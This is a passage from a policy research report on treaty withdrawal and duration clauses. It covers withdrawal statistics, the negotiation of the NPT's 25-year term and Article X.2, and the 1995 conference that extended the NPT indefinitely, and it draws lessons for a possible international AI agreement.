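Helfer also compiled the first broad count of withdrawals from treaties among three or more states, using the records of the UN and other organizations. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* later made a similar count from the UN register but separated out unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while others remain bound. Huikuri and Shim's *Never Let Me Go* (2024) studied bilateral investment treaties, under which two states protect each other's investors.

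| Study | Period of the count | Exits counted | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | 1,547 withdrawals of all kinds | 32,021 ratifications |
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | 572 unilateral exits, out of 1,430 withdrawals | 74,255 ratifications |
| Huikuri and Shim | 1995–2021 | 176 unilateral terminations | 2,536 treaty texts coded |

Withdrawals of all kinds come to about 5 percent of ratifications in Helfer's data and about 2 percent in Schmidt's. Unilateral exits come to less than 1 percent. In Helfer's data, withdrawals stayed level or fell slightly over about fifty years relative to the growing total of ratifications. But there are so many treaties that, even at this low rate, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days from 1975 onward.

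Many of these departures had no political significance. Foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from obsolete treaties. Under some labor and shipping conventions, a state that ratifies the revised version either leaves the old one automatically or must withdraw from it. Helfer's count includes these cases along with politically significant withdrawals. It excludes threats to withdraw, even successful ones, and notices that states retracted before they took effect. No register shows how many states stopped complying with a treaty without leaving it.

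The count also excludes treaties without a withdrawal clause, but states have left some of those too. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and several of its allies left the World Health Organization after the Second World War. They all came back within a few years and accepted the official view that they had only temporarily stopped participating. The lack of a withdrawal clause may have made it easier for everyone to act as if they had never left.

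Withdrawals are concentrated in a small number of treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 2004, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member by withdrawal. The share was 14 percent for treaties from the first five years after the war, at least partly because states had had more time to leave them. The risk of withdrawal from a permanent AI treaty would also accumulate over time.

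Terminations of investment treaties are also concentrated in a few states. India, Ecuador and Indonesia account for 121 of the 176 terminations, so a policy change by one government can end dozens of agreements. There are too few arms control cases to conclude much. Schmidt studied the first unilateral exit from each treaty that had one, and only nine of the 222 cases involved security treaties.

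### What happens to a state that leaves

Schmidt tested whether states that remain in a treaty become less willing to make other agreements with a state that leaves it, using the number of treaties they ratify each year that the departing state has already joined. A fall in this number could reflect a general decline in ratification, so Schmidt paired the remaining members with similar states outside the treaty and compared how each group's behavior changed. Schmidt matched the states on past cooperation with the departing state, trade, power and level of democracy.

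In the seven years beginning with the year an exit was announced, the members joined 7.9 percent fewer such treaties than the matched outsiders. For an average treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Every withdrawal is public, so if leaving a treaty gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, the outsiders should have become warier too, but their behavior did not change. Schmidt concludes that leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with the remaining members more than its general reputation.

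Exits that attracted more attention had larger effects. When a state left an economic or security treaty, its former partners also cooperated less with it on other subjects. This did not happen after exits from environmental or human rights treaties. Because there were few security cases, Schmidt added a study of France's 1966 departure from NATO's agreement on the status of forces.

The comparison is stronger than a plain correlation because the two groups followed similar paths before the exits, and no drop appeared when Schmidt treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. The comparison may still miss some differences, such as how much each member cared about the treaty. It also counts every ratification equally, so losing a major agreement looks the same as losing a minor one.

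A loss of this size would be a weak deterrent to leaving an AI agreement. A government that thought it was close to a decisive lead would be unlikely to stay in just because its partners might ratify 8 percent fewer of its other treaties. The loss is more likely to matter to a state that is only mildly dissatisfied. However, the departure of a leading AI developer could provoke a far stronger reaction than most of the exits in this sample, many of which were from treaties of little political importance.

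### Treaties and executive agreements

Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compares how long US treaties and executive agreements last. An executive agreement binds the United States internationally without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. As Koremenos describes the study, Nyarko took agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and checked when each one dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the government's list of current agreements. He analyzed the data with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. In any given year, treaties were less likely than executive agreements to disappear from the list, even after he controlled for subject, partner country, president and the degree of divided government. He took this as evidence that a treaty signals a more serious commitment.

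Koremenos objected that Nyarko's study left out how long each agreement was supposed to last. An agreement that expires as planned drops off the list just like one a government has abandoned. Her example was food aid. A US law originally intended to last three years led to many short executive agreements that supplied surplus American crops to developing countries. The United States and Taiwan made four of them in about a decade, changing the crops and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count a series like this as several failures, although the cooperation continued throughout.

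A survival analysis that ignores scheduled end dates can make treaties look far more durable than executive agreements, even when governments abandon both at the same rate. Suppose a sample contains 100 permanent treaties and 100 ten-year executive agreements, and governments abandon 2 percent of those remaining in each group every year. After ten years, about 82 of each are left. The remaining executive agreements then expire, while about 80 of the treaties are still in force a year later.

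To show that this could matter in practice, Koremenos examined the 76 agreements in her sample that involved the United States. The executive agreements were much more likely than the treaties to deal with uncertain subjects and to have a fixed term. She also argued that a permanent promise is not necessarily a serious one. The United States has joined human rights treaties of unlimited duration whose terms are so vague that they require little change, while the temporary coffee agreements obliged the United States to help enforce a cartel.

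Koremenos does not dispute Nyarko's observation that treaties stay on the list longer than executive agreements. But his inference about commitment is much weaker without data on planned duration. Koremenos shows that executive agreements tend to be short by design, but not that this accounts for the whole difference in survival. She studied only 76 agreements and did not repeat Nyarko's analysis with the planned end dates included. The natural next test would be to compare treaties and executive agreements with the same planned term, counting only those that end early. If treaties still lasted longer, Nyarko would have a good case. A government that puts a temporary AI deal into an executive agreement is not necessarily signaling that it intends to break it.

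### Clauses fit the problem

States choose treaty clauses, including those on planned duration, to fit the subject and the partner. Treaties with different clauses therefore usually differ in other ways too, which distorts comparisons between them. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect.

Huikuri and Shim calculated an effective commitment period for each investment treaty, the number of years it would stay in force after ratification even if a party gave notice the next day. They found that democracies whose firms invest abroad agree to longer commitments when the partner is less democratic. Their explanation is that a democratic government wants flexibility because its own policies may change, but gives some of it up when it does not trust the other side's institutions to protect investors. They found no such pattern when the investing country was an autocracy.

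Comparing how often strict and lenient treaties end early can mislead if states use strict clauses with partners they doubt. Suppose 100 treaties with trusted partners have lenient clauses, and 5 end early. Another 100 treaties with doubtful partners have strict clauses, and 15 end early, where 30 would have done so under lenient clauses. The strict treaties end early three times as often as the lenient ones, even though the strict clauses halved the number of early endings. The bias can also go the other way. If states make treaties permanent only when the subject is stable, permanent treaties will last longer even if the lack of an end date has no effect.

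A withdrawal clause can have an effect without being used. In Daßler and colleagues' model, powerful members avoid policies that would drive weaker members out, so nobody needs to threaten to leave. The clause would then shape the organization's decisions even if no state withdrew, and a researcher who looked only at withdrawals might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

These studies are therefore better evidence of what governments will accept than of what makes a treaty last. They show that fixed terms are common and that states often pair them with a right to withdraw, so an AI agreement with both would not seem unusual to foreign ministries. They do not show how much longer the agreement would last with a different clause. Researchers could estimate that only by comparing similar treaties that received different clauses for reasons unrelated to their prospects of lasting, and such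 cases are rare.

None of these studies counts how many fixed-term agreements their parties later made permanent, which is the question that matters most here. Koremenos says that many lead to one or more further fixed-term agreements, but she does not say how many become permanent. To find out, a researcher could start with every fixed-term agreement in a sample, note which ones allowed an indefinite extension, and follow each to its end date. The UN register would be a reasonable place to begin, because states file both new agreements and changes to existing ones there. The count would need to include agreements whose parties considered permanence and rejected it, since these attract much less attention than a success like the NPT.

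## Negotiating records: why the NPT began with 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT to be permanent, and neither put an end date in its first draft. The 25-year term resulted from a long argument with governments that did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever. Much of the American record of that argument is now public, including a formerly secret official history that the U.S. Department of State released in 2018.

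The treaty lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire any and accept international inspections, called safeguards, of their civilian nuclear material. In return, the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Governments discussed the text in Geneva at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), and the Soviet ambassador Alexei Roshchin worked out much of the text in private.

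### The permanent drafts

The American draft of August 1965 was to remain in force "indefinitely", and the Soviet draft of September 1965 was of "unlimited duration". Both let a state leave on three months' notice under the supreme-interests clause, which came from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The American draft also provided for a review conference, which the Soviets initially saw no need for. According to ACDA's administrative history, the Soviets agreed to a conference five years after the treaty took effect in exchange for a concession on amendments.

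American officials expected objections to a permanent treaty and hoped the review conference would answer them. A March 1967 briefing paper, *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, addressed the argument that non-nuclear states should be free to leave if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. It answered that the review was adequate, and that a state could already withdraw if this failure jeopardized its security. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical draft treaties, still with no end date.

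### Why allies objected

Italy led the opposition in the Geneva committee. Its representative, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against imprisoning future generations "in an iron corset" that might burst because it could not adjust to changing conditions. Ambassador Egidio Ortona told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a permanent commitment by the non-nuclear states would imply a political disparity between them and the nuclear powers. ACDA's *Current NPT Issues*, a September 1967 memorandum to Rusk, judged that Italy's real concerns were its long-term security and its formal inferiority to other European powers, notably France. It added that the Italian parliament would have difficulty accepting any treaty of unlimited duration.

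West Germany had no seat but mattered more, because the Soviets insisted that it join. In April, the US Embassy in Bonn (1967) reported that Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger objected to unlimited duration. By September, according to ACDA, he was extremely reluctant to sign a treaty that would "cement Germany's position forever". He proposed an initial period of 10 to 20 years, after which a country could leave for reasons less serious than a threat to its supreme interests. Fischer (1992), in *The 1995 NPT Extension Conference*, says that West Germany and Italy proposed only five or ten years. German preferences may have changed during the talks, or different officials may have named different numbers.

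George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel at the time, later described a further motive (Bunn 1994). Germany and Italy relied on their alliance with the United States as a substitute for their own nuclear weapons. Because the alliance was not of unlimited duration, they did not want to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely.

Switzerland, which also had no seat, sent the committee a written statement calling a permanent commitment "hardly conceivable" in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable as nuclear science. It preferred a definite period, followed by a conference to decide on renewal. It also said that the non-nuclear states could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers made no progress on limiting arms.

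The Swiss point about technology fits Koremenos's view that uncertainty leads states to choose fixed terms. The complaints about rank fit it less well, because everyone already knew which states would keep their weapons. The governments that complained wanted a limited term partly to keep some leverage over the nuclear powers.

### Italy's proposals

Early in 1967, Italy and Japan suggested that a party should be free to leave if there was no progress toward nuclear disarmament within five years. Rusk told the Italian ambassador in February that the Soviets would not negotiate on this, and remarked that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation. Italy then produced three formulas, whose wording survives in ACDA's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967). Each kept the supreme-interests clause and added a second way out after a review conference:

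1. States that raised no objections after the conference would be "understood to confirm their adherence to the treaty".
2. The treaty would be of unlimited duration for all parties that tacitly confirmed their adherence. A party that did not intend to confirm had to notify the depositary governments, which keep the treaty's official records, within six months of the end of the conference. Its notice would take effect three months later.
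3. A party could leave on the same timetable if it believed that the purposes in the preamble, or the treaty's provisions, were not being fulfilled.

The third formula was aimed at disarmament, which the preamble listed among the treaty's goals. But each state would have judged for itself whether those goals were being met, so the condition would not have stopped a government that wanted to leave.

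Italy later proposed longer terms. In August 1967 Ortona asked for 15 years, subject to renewal, and in September President Giuseppe Saragat spoke of 20. On 24 October Italy formally proposed that the treaty last an unspecified "X years". It would then renew automatically, for terms of the same length, for every government that had not given six months' notice that it intended to withdraw.

Under both the July formulas and the October amendment, a state that did nothing would stay in the treaty. Thomas Graham, later general counsel of ACDA, noted in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that governments did not want to bind themselves forever, but that a treaty that ended unless they acted could revive all the original political fights. The October amendment would have avoided both problems. But it would also have created regular dates on which any state could leave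 without giving a reason, and the United States had already objected to such dates in July.

### The "eight months pregnant" argument

On 5 July 1967 Robert Kranich of ACDA handed a talking paper to Rinaldo Petrignani, a counselor at the Italian embassy in Washington. It argued that an exit after the first review conference would in effect limit the treaty to five years and that the Soviets would reject it. If early withdrawals wrecked the treaty, negotiating a new one could take so long that more states would acquire nuclear weapons in the meantime.

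The paper also predicted how states would behave before the exit date. American officials called this the "eight months pregnant" argument, because a state could come close to having a bomb without breaking the treaty. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The treaty bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons but not preparations for manufacture.
2. A state that may leave on a known date, for any reason, can prepare while the treaty is in force and then leave at the earliest opportunity.
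3. Other states cannot be sure of its intentions, so they may feel that they have to prepare too.
4. When the date arrives, several states are close to a weapon and each has more reason to leave.

The paper states the first three steps fairly directly and leaves the fourth implicit. Petrignani replied that safeguards would prevent such preparations. Kranich answered that parties could lawfully run power reactors and stockpile plutonium, and that safeguards could detect only the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. He thought a ban on preparations would be impossible to negotiate or police. Petrignani said he had never quite understood the argument before but now did.

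As Kranich said, the draft treaty permitted preparation involving reactors and plutonium, but it barred non-nuclear states from seeking or receiving help in making weapons. In general, the more preparatory steps an agreement bans, the less a state can do before it ends. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs would be highly vulnerable to such preparation, since governments could build data centers and stockpile chips until the day it ended.

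Verification solves less of the problem than Petrignani hoped. It gives rivals a rough idea of how much plutonium a country has, but not of what its government plans to do with it after the exit date. A large stockpile that is fully accounted for could still alarm the neighbors.

The third step therefore depends on what rivals expect of each other. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by preparing and 20 units if a rival leaves while it is unprepared. It should prepare if it puts the chance of the rival leaving above 5 percent. If two rivals each put that chance at 3 percent, neither prepares. But if one builds up plutonium for its power industry and the other's estimate rises to 10 percent, the second will start preparing, which gives the first a reason to do the same. A known exit date makes such a spiral possible, but the spiral need not start if each state is confident the other will stay.

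Making the treaty permanent does not remove the danger, because states can still withdraw under the supreme-interests clause. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the finished treaty, withdraw and quickly acquire weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). A scheduled exit makes this easier, because a state needs no excuse to leave and all states know when to be ready. The talking paper offers no evidence of how much difference this makes. It is a prediction by officials trying to dissuade Italy from a proposal, and it mentions no earlier treaty that had unraveled this way.

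The length of the term also matters. A government that could leave after five years might, if cautious, begin preparing almost at once, but with a 25-year term it could wait. Only five months after the talking paper, Washington itself proposed letting each state leave after 25 years. Its delegation in Geneva had argued that such a treaty would contain the problem "for as long a period as we can reasonably foresee". American officials may have thought that hedging mattered much less over so long a term, or decided that allied support was worth the risk.

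### How the superpowers settled on a conference

The 25-year term seems to have come from American soundings of the Soviets. After talks with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in June 1967, Rusk told Ortona that Moscow would probably not accept less. In October, members of the Soviet delegation said privately that no shorter period was worth considering. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* cites the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker for another explanation, that the nuclear era was itself barely 25 years old. Both may be true, but the declassified papers support the first more directly.

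On 21 October the American delegation sent Washington two possible designs. The first would let a majority at a review conference decide whether parties could leave after 25 years. The delegation predicted that Germany and Italy would not regard this as a real right to leave, since a majority would almost certainly refuse permission if the treaty was working. The second would let each state decide for itself after hearing the conference discussion. The delegation thought this would win support in Germany, Italy and possibly Japan, and Foster presented it to the Soviets on 2 December.

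| Design | After the initial term | How an unwilling state could leave without invoking its supreme interests |
|---|---|---|
| Italian amendment, October 1967 | The treaty renews for every state that stays silent | By giving six months' notice |
| First American option, October 1967 | A conference votes on whether states may leave | Only if a majority allows it |
| Second American option, offered in December 1967 | A conference considers extending the treaty | By its own decision after the conference |
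| Article X.2, January 1968 | A conference chooses how long the treaty continues | Only when the treaty ends for everyone, if the majority sets an end date |

The Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev asked whether the treaty would continue or lapse if the conference could not reach a decision. The Americans thought a deadlock very unlikely. Their delegation recommended telling the Soviets that the treaty would continue until the conference decided, since the text set no fixed duration. Roshchin worried that other governments would ask for less once they saw the number 25. Foster replied that the proposal provided for extending the treaty after 25 years and did not limit it to that term.

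In January 1968 the Soviets proposed the wording that became Article X.2. It omitted two sentences from the American draft that gave each party an explicit right to leave after the conference, according to the second part of the U.S. State Department's history. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, objected that withdrawal would now depend either on the will of the majority or on the supreme-interests clause, which states might then stretch to cover lesser reasons. Roshchin answered that one article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described withdrawal. The United States accepted the Soviet text as part of a package that also settled the long dispute over safeguards, but reserved the right to propose changes. The superpowers presented the new draft on 18 January.

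According to Bunn, the drafters took the idea of successive periods from Italy but rejected easy individual exit. This left what he called "group withdrawal", in which the majority could let the treaty end for everyone but no state could use the occasion to leave alone. Italy tried again in February, asking for a right to withdraw every 25 years, but the superpowers did not add it.

### What Article X.2 allows

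Article X.2 calls for a conference 25 years after the treaty enters into force to decide whether it will continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". The decision requires a majority of all the parties, not just of those that attend or vote. Bunn calculated before the conference that with 170 parties, this would take 86 votes.

As Fischer puts it, the conference decides how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it, so it cannot end the treaty at once. A majority could still choose a single short extension, after which the treaty would expire. Graham thought even a one-week extension would be technically acceptable, though contrary to the spirit of the clause. The text provides for only one such conference, so Bunn warned that a short extension might leave the parties with no lawful way to extend the treaty again.

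The word "periods" puzzled Bunn, since two periods of 25 years would be the same as one of 50 if nothing happened between them. He concluded from the Italian proposals that the parties could choose a series of periods, each following automatically unless a later conference voted to stop. The treaty would still have continued by default, as Italy had proposed, but the power to object would have belonged to a majority of the parties rather than to each state.

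The article does not specify what happens if the conference fails to decide. Graham argued that the treaty would continue. The American delegation's answer to Timerbaev's question supports him, but it concerned an earlier draft, and one delegation's recommendation does not prove that the parties agreed. Egypt's position is better evidence for Graham's view. It told the committee in February 1968 that it would accept the clause only if the clause did not make it possible to terminate the treaty after 25 years. Yet by the late 1980s India and Nigeria were speaking of a treaty that would "expire" in 1995. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by adding a sentence on what happens if the conference deadlocks.

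Graham also concluded that the conference could not attach new substantive conditions to an extension without amending the treaty. An amendment needs a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. Prolonging the treaty was therefore much easier than changing it, so states that disliked its terms had little to bargain with except their votes on its length.

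### Whether the fixed term won signatures

There is good evidence that the drafters meant the 25-year clause to bring in reluctant allies. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) summarizes research by Bunn and two colleagues, which found that the superpowers included the clause to get Italy and Germany to agree. The cables and memoranda from 1967 support this finding.

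It is much harder to show that the clause worked. The American delegation had expected the option of individual exit to win over the allies, but the Soviets removed it. On 23 January 1968, five days after the new draft appeared, the US Embassy in Bonn (1968) reported that Kiesinger was still criticizing the treaty's "inflexibility" as a danger to West Germany's longer-term security. Spain asked for a 20-year term. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected in April to giving up the nuclear option even for 25 years.

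Italy voted for the final text but was not ready to sign in 1968. West Germany signed only after Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor in 1969. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973, after the Labor Party had come to power. In West Germany and Australia, changes of government seem to have mattered at least as much as the 25-year term. The allies had also won other concessions by then, including a role for Europe's own nuclear inspectors and assurances about NATO's nuclear arrangements, so nobody can isolate the effect of the fixed term by looking at who signed.

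The surviving papers also have gaps. The National Security Archive warns that its collection came from a fairly narrow search of State Department files, generally lacks the White House's view and cannot replace research in other countries' archives. The official histories add ACDA's side but describe foreign governments mostly from the American point of view. The best proof that Article X.2 mattered would be cabinet records from Bonn or Rome showing that ministers rejected a permanent treaty and then accepted this one because of that clause. Without such records, it is reasonable to say that the clause made a compromise easier, but not that the treaty would have failed otherwise. By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections to permanence, and the bargaining power that the clause created had passed to the non-aligned states.

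## The 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent

Article X.2 of the NPT called for one conference to decide how long the treaty would continue. The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Over four weeks, the parties also had to review how the treaty had worked since 1990, as they did every five years. Since the negotiations of the 1960s, the Cold War had ended, all five recognized nuclear powers had joined the treaty, and South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined too. But the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, thought the nuclear powers had done far too little to disarm, and many of its members did not want to give up the treaty's end date without getting something in return.

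### The options

Article X.2 let the parties extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for several fixed periods. It did not specify how one period would lead to the next, so governments came to the conference with several proposals for this. The votes in the table are based on the 178 parties to the treaty in 1995.

| Option | What happens when a period ends | Votes needed at that point | Supporters |
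|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There is no end date | None | The United States, Russia and most of Europe |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends, on most legal readings | Article X.2 provides for no further vote | Nigeria, at first |
| Rolling periods with a vote to stop | Another period begins | 90 to end the treaty | Indonesia and its allies |
| Rolling periods with a vote to continue | The treaty ends | 90 to keep the treaty | South Africa, before the conference |
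| A repeat of Article X.2 | A new conference chooses from the same options | 90 for any choice | Venezuela and Kenya, at first |

The two kinds of rolling extension can produce opposite results from the same opinions. Suppose when a period ends, 80 parties want the treaty to continue, 50 want it to end, and 48 are absent or undecided. The treaty continues for another 25 years if stopping it takes 90 votes, but it ends if continuing it takes 90, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents.

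Some non-aligned governments had earlier proposed extending the treaty for only about two years, to force the nuclear powers to finish a nuclear test ban first. Bunn thought this could end the treaty by accident, since a second extension conference in 1997 might have been illegal. Even if the treaty survived, states with the expertise to build nuclear weapons might have spent the two years preparing to do so in case it did not. American officials had described this hedging problem to Italy in 1967.

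Bunn proposed a compromise in which the treaty would continue for successive 25-year periods unless a conference voted to stop. The treaty could then last forever, but the non-nuclear states would keep a way to end it if disarmament stalled. This also avoided the legal difficulty, because a later conference that voted to stop would not be extending the treaty. Bunn recommended this option if no very large majority favored permanence by the start of 1995. He feared that making the treaty permanent by a bare majority would anger the states that lost the vote, and that some of them might withdraw.

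The parties could also have failed to decide. Egypt and Syria suggested suspending the conference until more states, especially Israel, had joined the treaty. A suspension would have tested Graham's 1989 view that the treaty would continue even if the parties made no decision.

### How the majority formed

The treaty had 178 parties, so making it permanent required 90 votes, and an absent state in effect voted no. In the opening debate, 116 governments spoke and 78 explicitly asked for indefinite extension, according to *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a detailed account by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Several states that did not speak had already declared their support elsewhere. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, concluded that a majority supported indefinite extension.

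Canada tried to prove that a majority supported permanence by collecting signatures for a one-sentence resolution that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". In the middle of the third week it still had fewer than 90. Sweden and New Zealand supported permanence but held off signing until the end. Some governments disliked the secrecy, since Canada was rumored to show the full list only to states that had signed. Others feared that a completed list would end the talks on disarmament commitments. The count passed 90 only as the 5 May deadline approached.

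Published accounts differ slightly on how many states sponsored the proposal for indefinite extension. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) lists 103 original sponsors, including Canada, and eight that joined later, 111 in all. Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, give 104, probably because the Philippines signed at the last moment. Indonesia's rival proposal for rolling 25-year periods had 11 sponsors at first and 14 later. Of the treaty's 178 parties, 175 attended the conference. North Korea stopped taking part in decisions shortly before the end, so the Acronym Institute counts 174 in the extension decision.

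The majority owed much to a long campaign by the United States, Russia, Britain and France. They obtained endorsements from NATO, the European Union and other bodies, then lobbied non-aligned governments one at a time. The United States and others made diplomatic approaches to South Africa almost weekly. Mexico was in a currency crisis and did little to promote its own proposal. Venezuela's ambassador, who had devised the plan to repeat Article X.2, resigned in the final week when his government signed the Canadian text. Iran's delegate complained that the nuclear powers and their allies had sought support "by any means possible".

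Dhanapala and Rydell are more cautious, writing that the nuclear powers "allegedly" exerted pressure. They also think concessions won votes. In January 1995 the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the planned test ban after ten years. In April Britain and France stopped asking for exceptions to the ban, and the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on helping non-nuclear states that came under nuclear attack. Neither account can show how many governments would have supported permanence without the pressure. Some had their own reasons to support it, since a shaky treaty could have cut off their nuclear trade or encouraged a neighbor to build a bomb.

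The opposition was also badly organized. For months, leading non-aligned states had rejected extending the treaty in rolling 25-year periods because they thought this was too close to permanence. Nigeria hoped for an extension of 10 to 15 years, and Egypt was preoccupied with Israel. South Africa tried to win support for a rolling 25-year extension but gave up less than a month before the conference. The leading states finally adopted the idea at a ministerial meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, on 25–27 April, when the New York conference was in its second week. By then, many non-aligned members had promised to vote for permanence. Benin and other African states refused to change their minds, and the meeting ended without a common position.

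### Why the majority did not call a vote

Indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, apparently enough to win a vote. One obstacle to holding that vote was that the parties had never agreed on how to conduct it. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, including some that were ready to support indefinite extension. The preparatory meetings did not resolve the dispute, and the rules that the conference finally adopted on 10 May did not settle it either.

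Malaysia said afterwards that a secret ballot would have changed the result. That seems unlikely, although nobody can check. At least 22 of the 111 sponsors would have had to defect to leave fewer than 90 votes for permanence, and more if other supporters, such as South Africa, had also voted for it.

Mexico's proposal was a more practical threat. It would also have made the treaty permanent, but it added recommendations on disarmament, a test ban and stronger reviews. The parties had agreed to vote on all the proposals at the same time. If 22 of Canada's sponsors had preferred the Mexican text, neither proposal might have reached 90 votes in the first round, even though a large majority wanted permanence. The conference had planned further rounds to eliminate proposals, so permanence would probably still have won, but perhaps in the Mexican version.

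Dhanapala also thought a divided vote would damage the treaty by showing how little confidence many members had in it. His private soundings suggested that most supporters of permanence wanted something more on disarmament and would prefer a consensus. On 19 April, South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, had already supported indefinite extension "in principle" and proposed a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. The principles would serve as a "yardstick" for judging every party's conduct. He ruled out making the treaty conditional on them, because it might then collapse if the nuclear powers failed to meet them.

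Some non-aligned diplomats called the speech a betrayal. Dhanapala saw that it offered opponents a different kind of leverage, and he asked South Africa to start drafting. He then negotiated the texts in a group of 25 states that included the nuclear powers, Canada, Indonesia, Iran, Egypt and Mexico. After the failure at Bandung, Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, came to New York and pressed for explicit links between the documents. Indonesia also got longer preparatory meetings and had "objectives" added to the principles.

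Dhanapala's draft of 7 May said that the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. He deleted "by consensus" because some governments objected that they were not part of any consensus for permanence. The final text states that, "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty", the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely. Canada's list made the majority hard to deny, and an opponent could accept it as a fact without endorsing the result.

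### Egypt and the Middle East

The remaining dispute was over Israel, which had never joined the NPT and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. According to Graham, a senior member of the American delegation in 1995, Egypt had told Washington in 1994 that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel first took a concrete step toward membership. Israel took no such step, and in the last week of the conference 14 Arab states introduced a resolution calling on Israel by name to join.

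The United States refused to single out Israel. Negotiators then considered naming every Middle Eastern state outside the treaty, but Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear facilities, did not want to be listed beside Israel. The compromise called on all states in the region "without exception" to join and to accept inspections, and urged progress toward a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arab sponsors considered it too weak to put their names to. Dhanapala therefore asked the United States, Britain and Russia to sponsor it, and their backing gave the milder text more weight.

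The conference met just after noon on 11 May. Dhanapala noted that a majority clearly existed, asked whether anyone objected to adopting the documents without a vote, and brought down the gavel. Malaysia, Nigeria, Egypt and Syria did not object, but their speeches afterwards showed how limited the agreement was. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia states "categorically" that indefinite extension did not have the consensus of the conference. Nigeria, Egypt and Syria also stated for the record that they did not support it.

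American power helps explain why a majority supported permanent extension, but it does not explain everything that majority accepted. The United States got the unconditional permanence it wanted. It also had to accept a disarmament program and sponsor a Middle East resolution that grew out of Arab criticism of Israel's position. Opponents had little chance of defeating permanence, but they could still force the nuclear powers into a public fight over it.

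### The package

The conference adopted three decisions and a resolution. The first decision kept a review conference every five years and added preparatory meetings, normally lasting ten working days, in each of the three years before it. These meetings would discuss how to carry out the treaty as well as procedure. Reviews would "look forward as well as back", so parties should identify future steps instead of only arguing about past failures.

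The second decision set out twenty principles and objectives. Its main disarmament provisions were:

- completing negotiations on a treaty banning all nuclear tests no later than 1996, with "utmost restraint" on testing until it took effect;
- starting negotiations immediately on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

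The test ban was the only disarmament commitment with a deadline. Mexico and others wanted a promise not to test at all until the ban was in place, but France and China insisted on "utmost restraint", which they could interpret for themselves. The nuclear powers also blocked any timetable for eliminating their weapons.

The third decision made the treaty permanent, and the Middle East resolution followed as a separate text. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, called the whole result "permanence with accountability". The Philippines, which had sponsored the Canadian resolution, described the new review arrangements as "sugar coated mechanisms" to make permanence more palatable.

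### Was the extension conditional?

Governments disagreed about the package as soon as they adopted it. Graham told reporters the extension was legally binding, while the decisions on reviews and principles were only "politically binding". Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Indonesia said the three decisions were equally important, and Egypt counted the Middle East resolution as a fourth part of the package.

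Graham has much the better legal case. The operative sentence gives only one ground for extending the treaty, which is that a majority supported it. The preamble refers to the decisions on reviews and principles but does not make the extension depend on them, and it does not mention the Middle East resolution. Apart from the 1996 date for finishing the test-ban talks, no text sets the nuclear powers a deadline. None names a body to judge whether they have kept their promises, or a consequence if they have not. A real condition would need all of these and, on Graham's 1989 reading, an amendment to the treaty.

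Iran was describing a real bargain, though. Dhanapala and Rydell are convinced that the states would never have accepted permanence without a vote if the other documents had not been offered too. When the extension was adopted, the non-nuclear states had completely fulfilled their side of this bargain, while the nuclear powers had fulfilled almost none of theirs.

A government is expected to keep a politically binding promise but has no legal duty to do so. If it breaks the promise, it may lose trust and votes, but the other parties gain no legal ground to suspend or end the treaty. Such a promise can still matter legally, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. A state could argue that the 1995 principles clarify the NPT's vague but legally binding duty to negotiate in good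 faith on disarmament.

Graham later warned that failure to meet the commitments, especially on reducing arsenals, would endanger the treaty's permanent status. The extension would not lapse automatically, so the danger was that disappointed members would withdraw, as the treaty already allowed, or stop taking it seriously.

### What became of the promises

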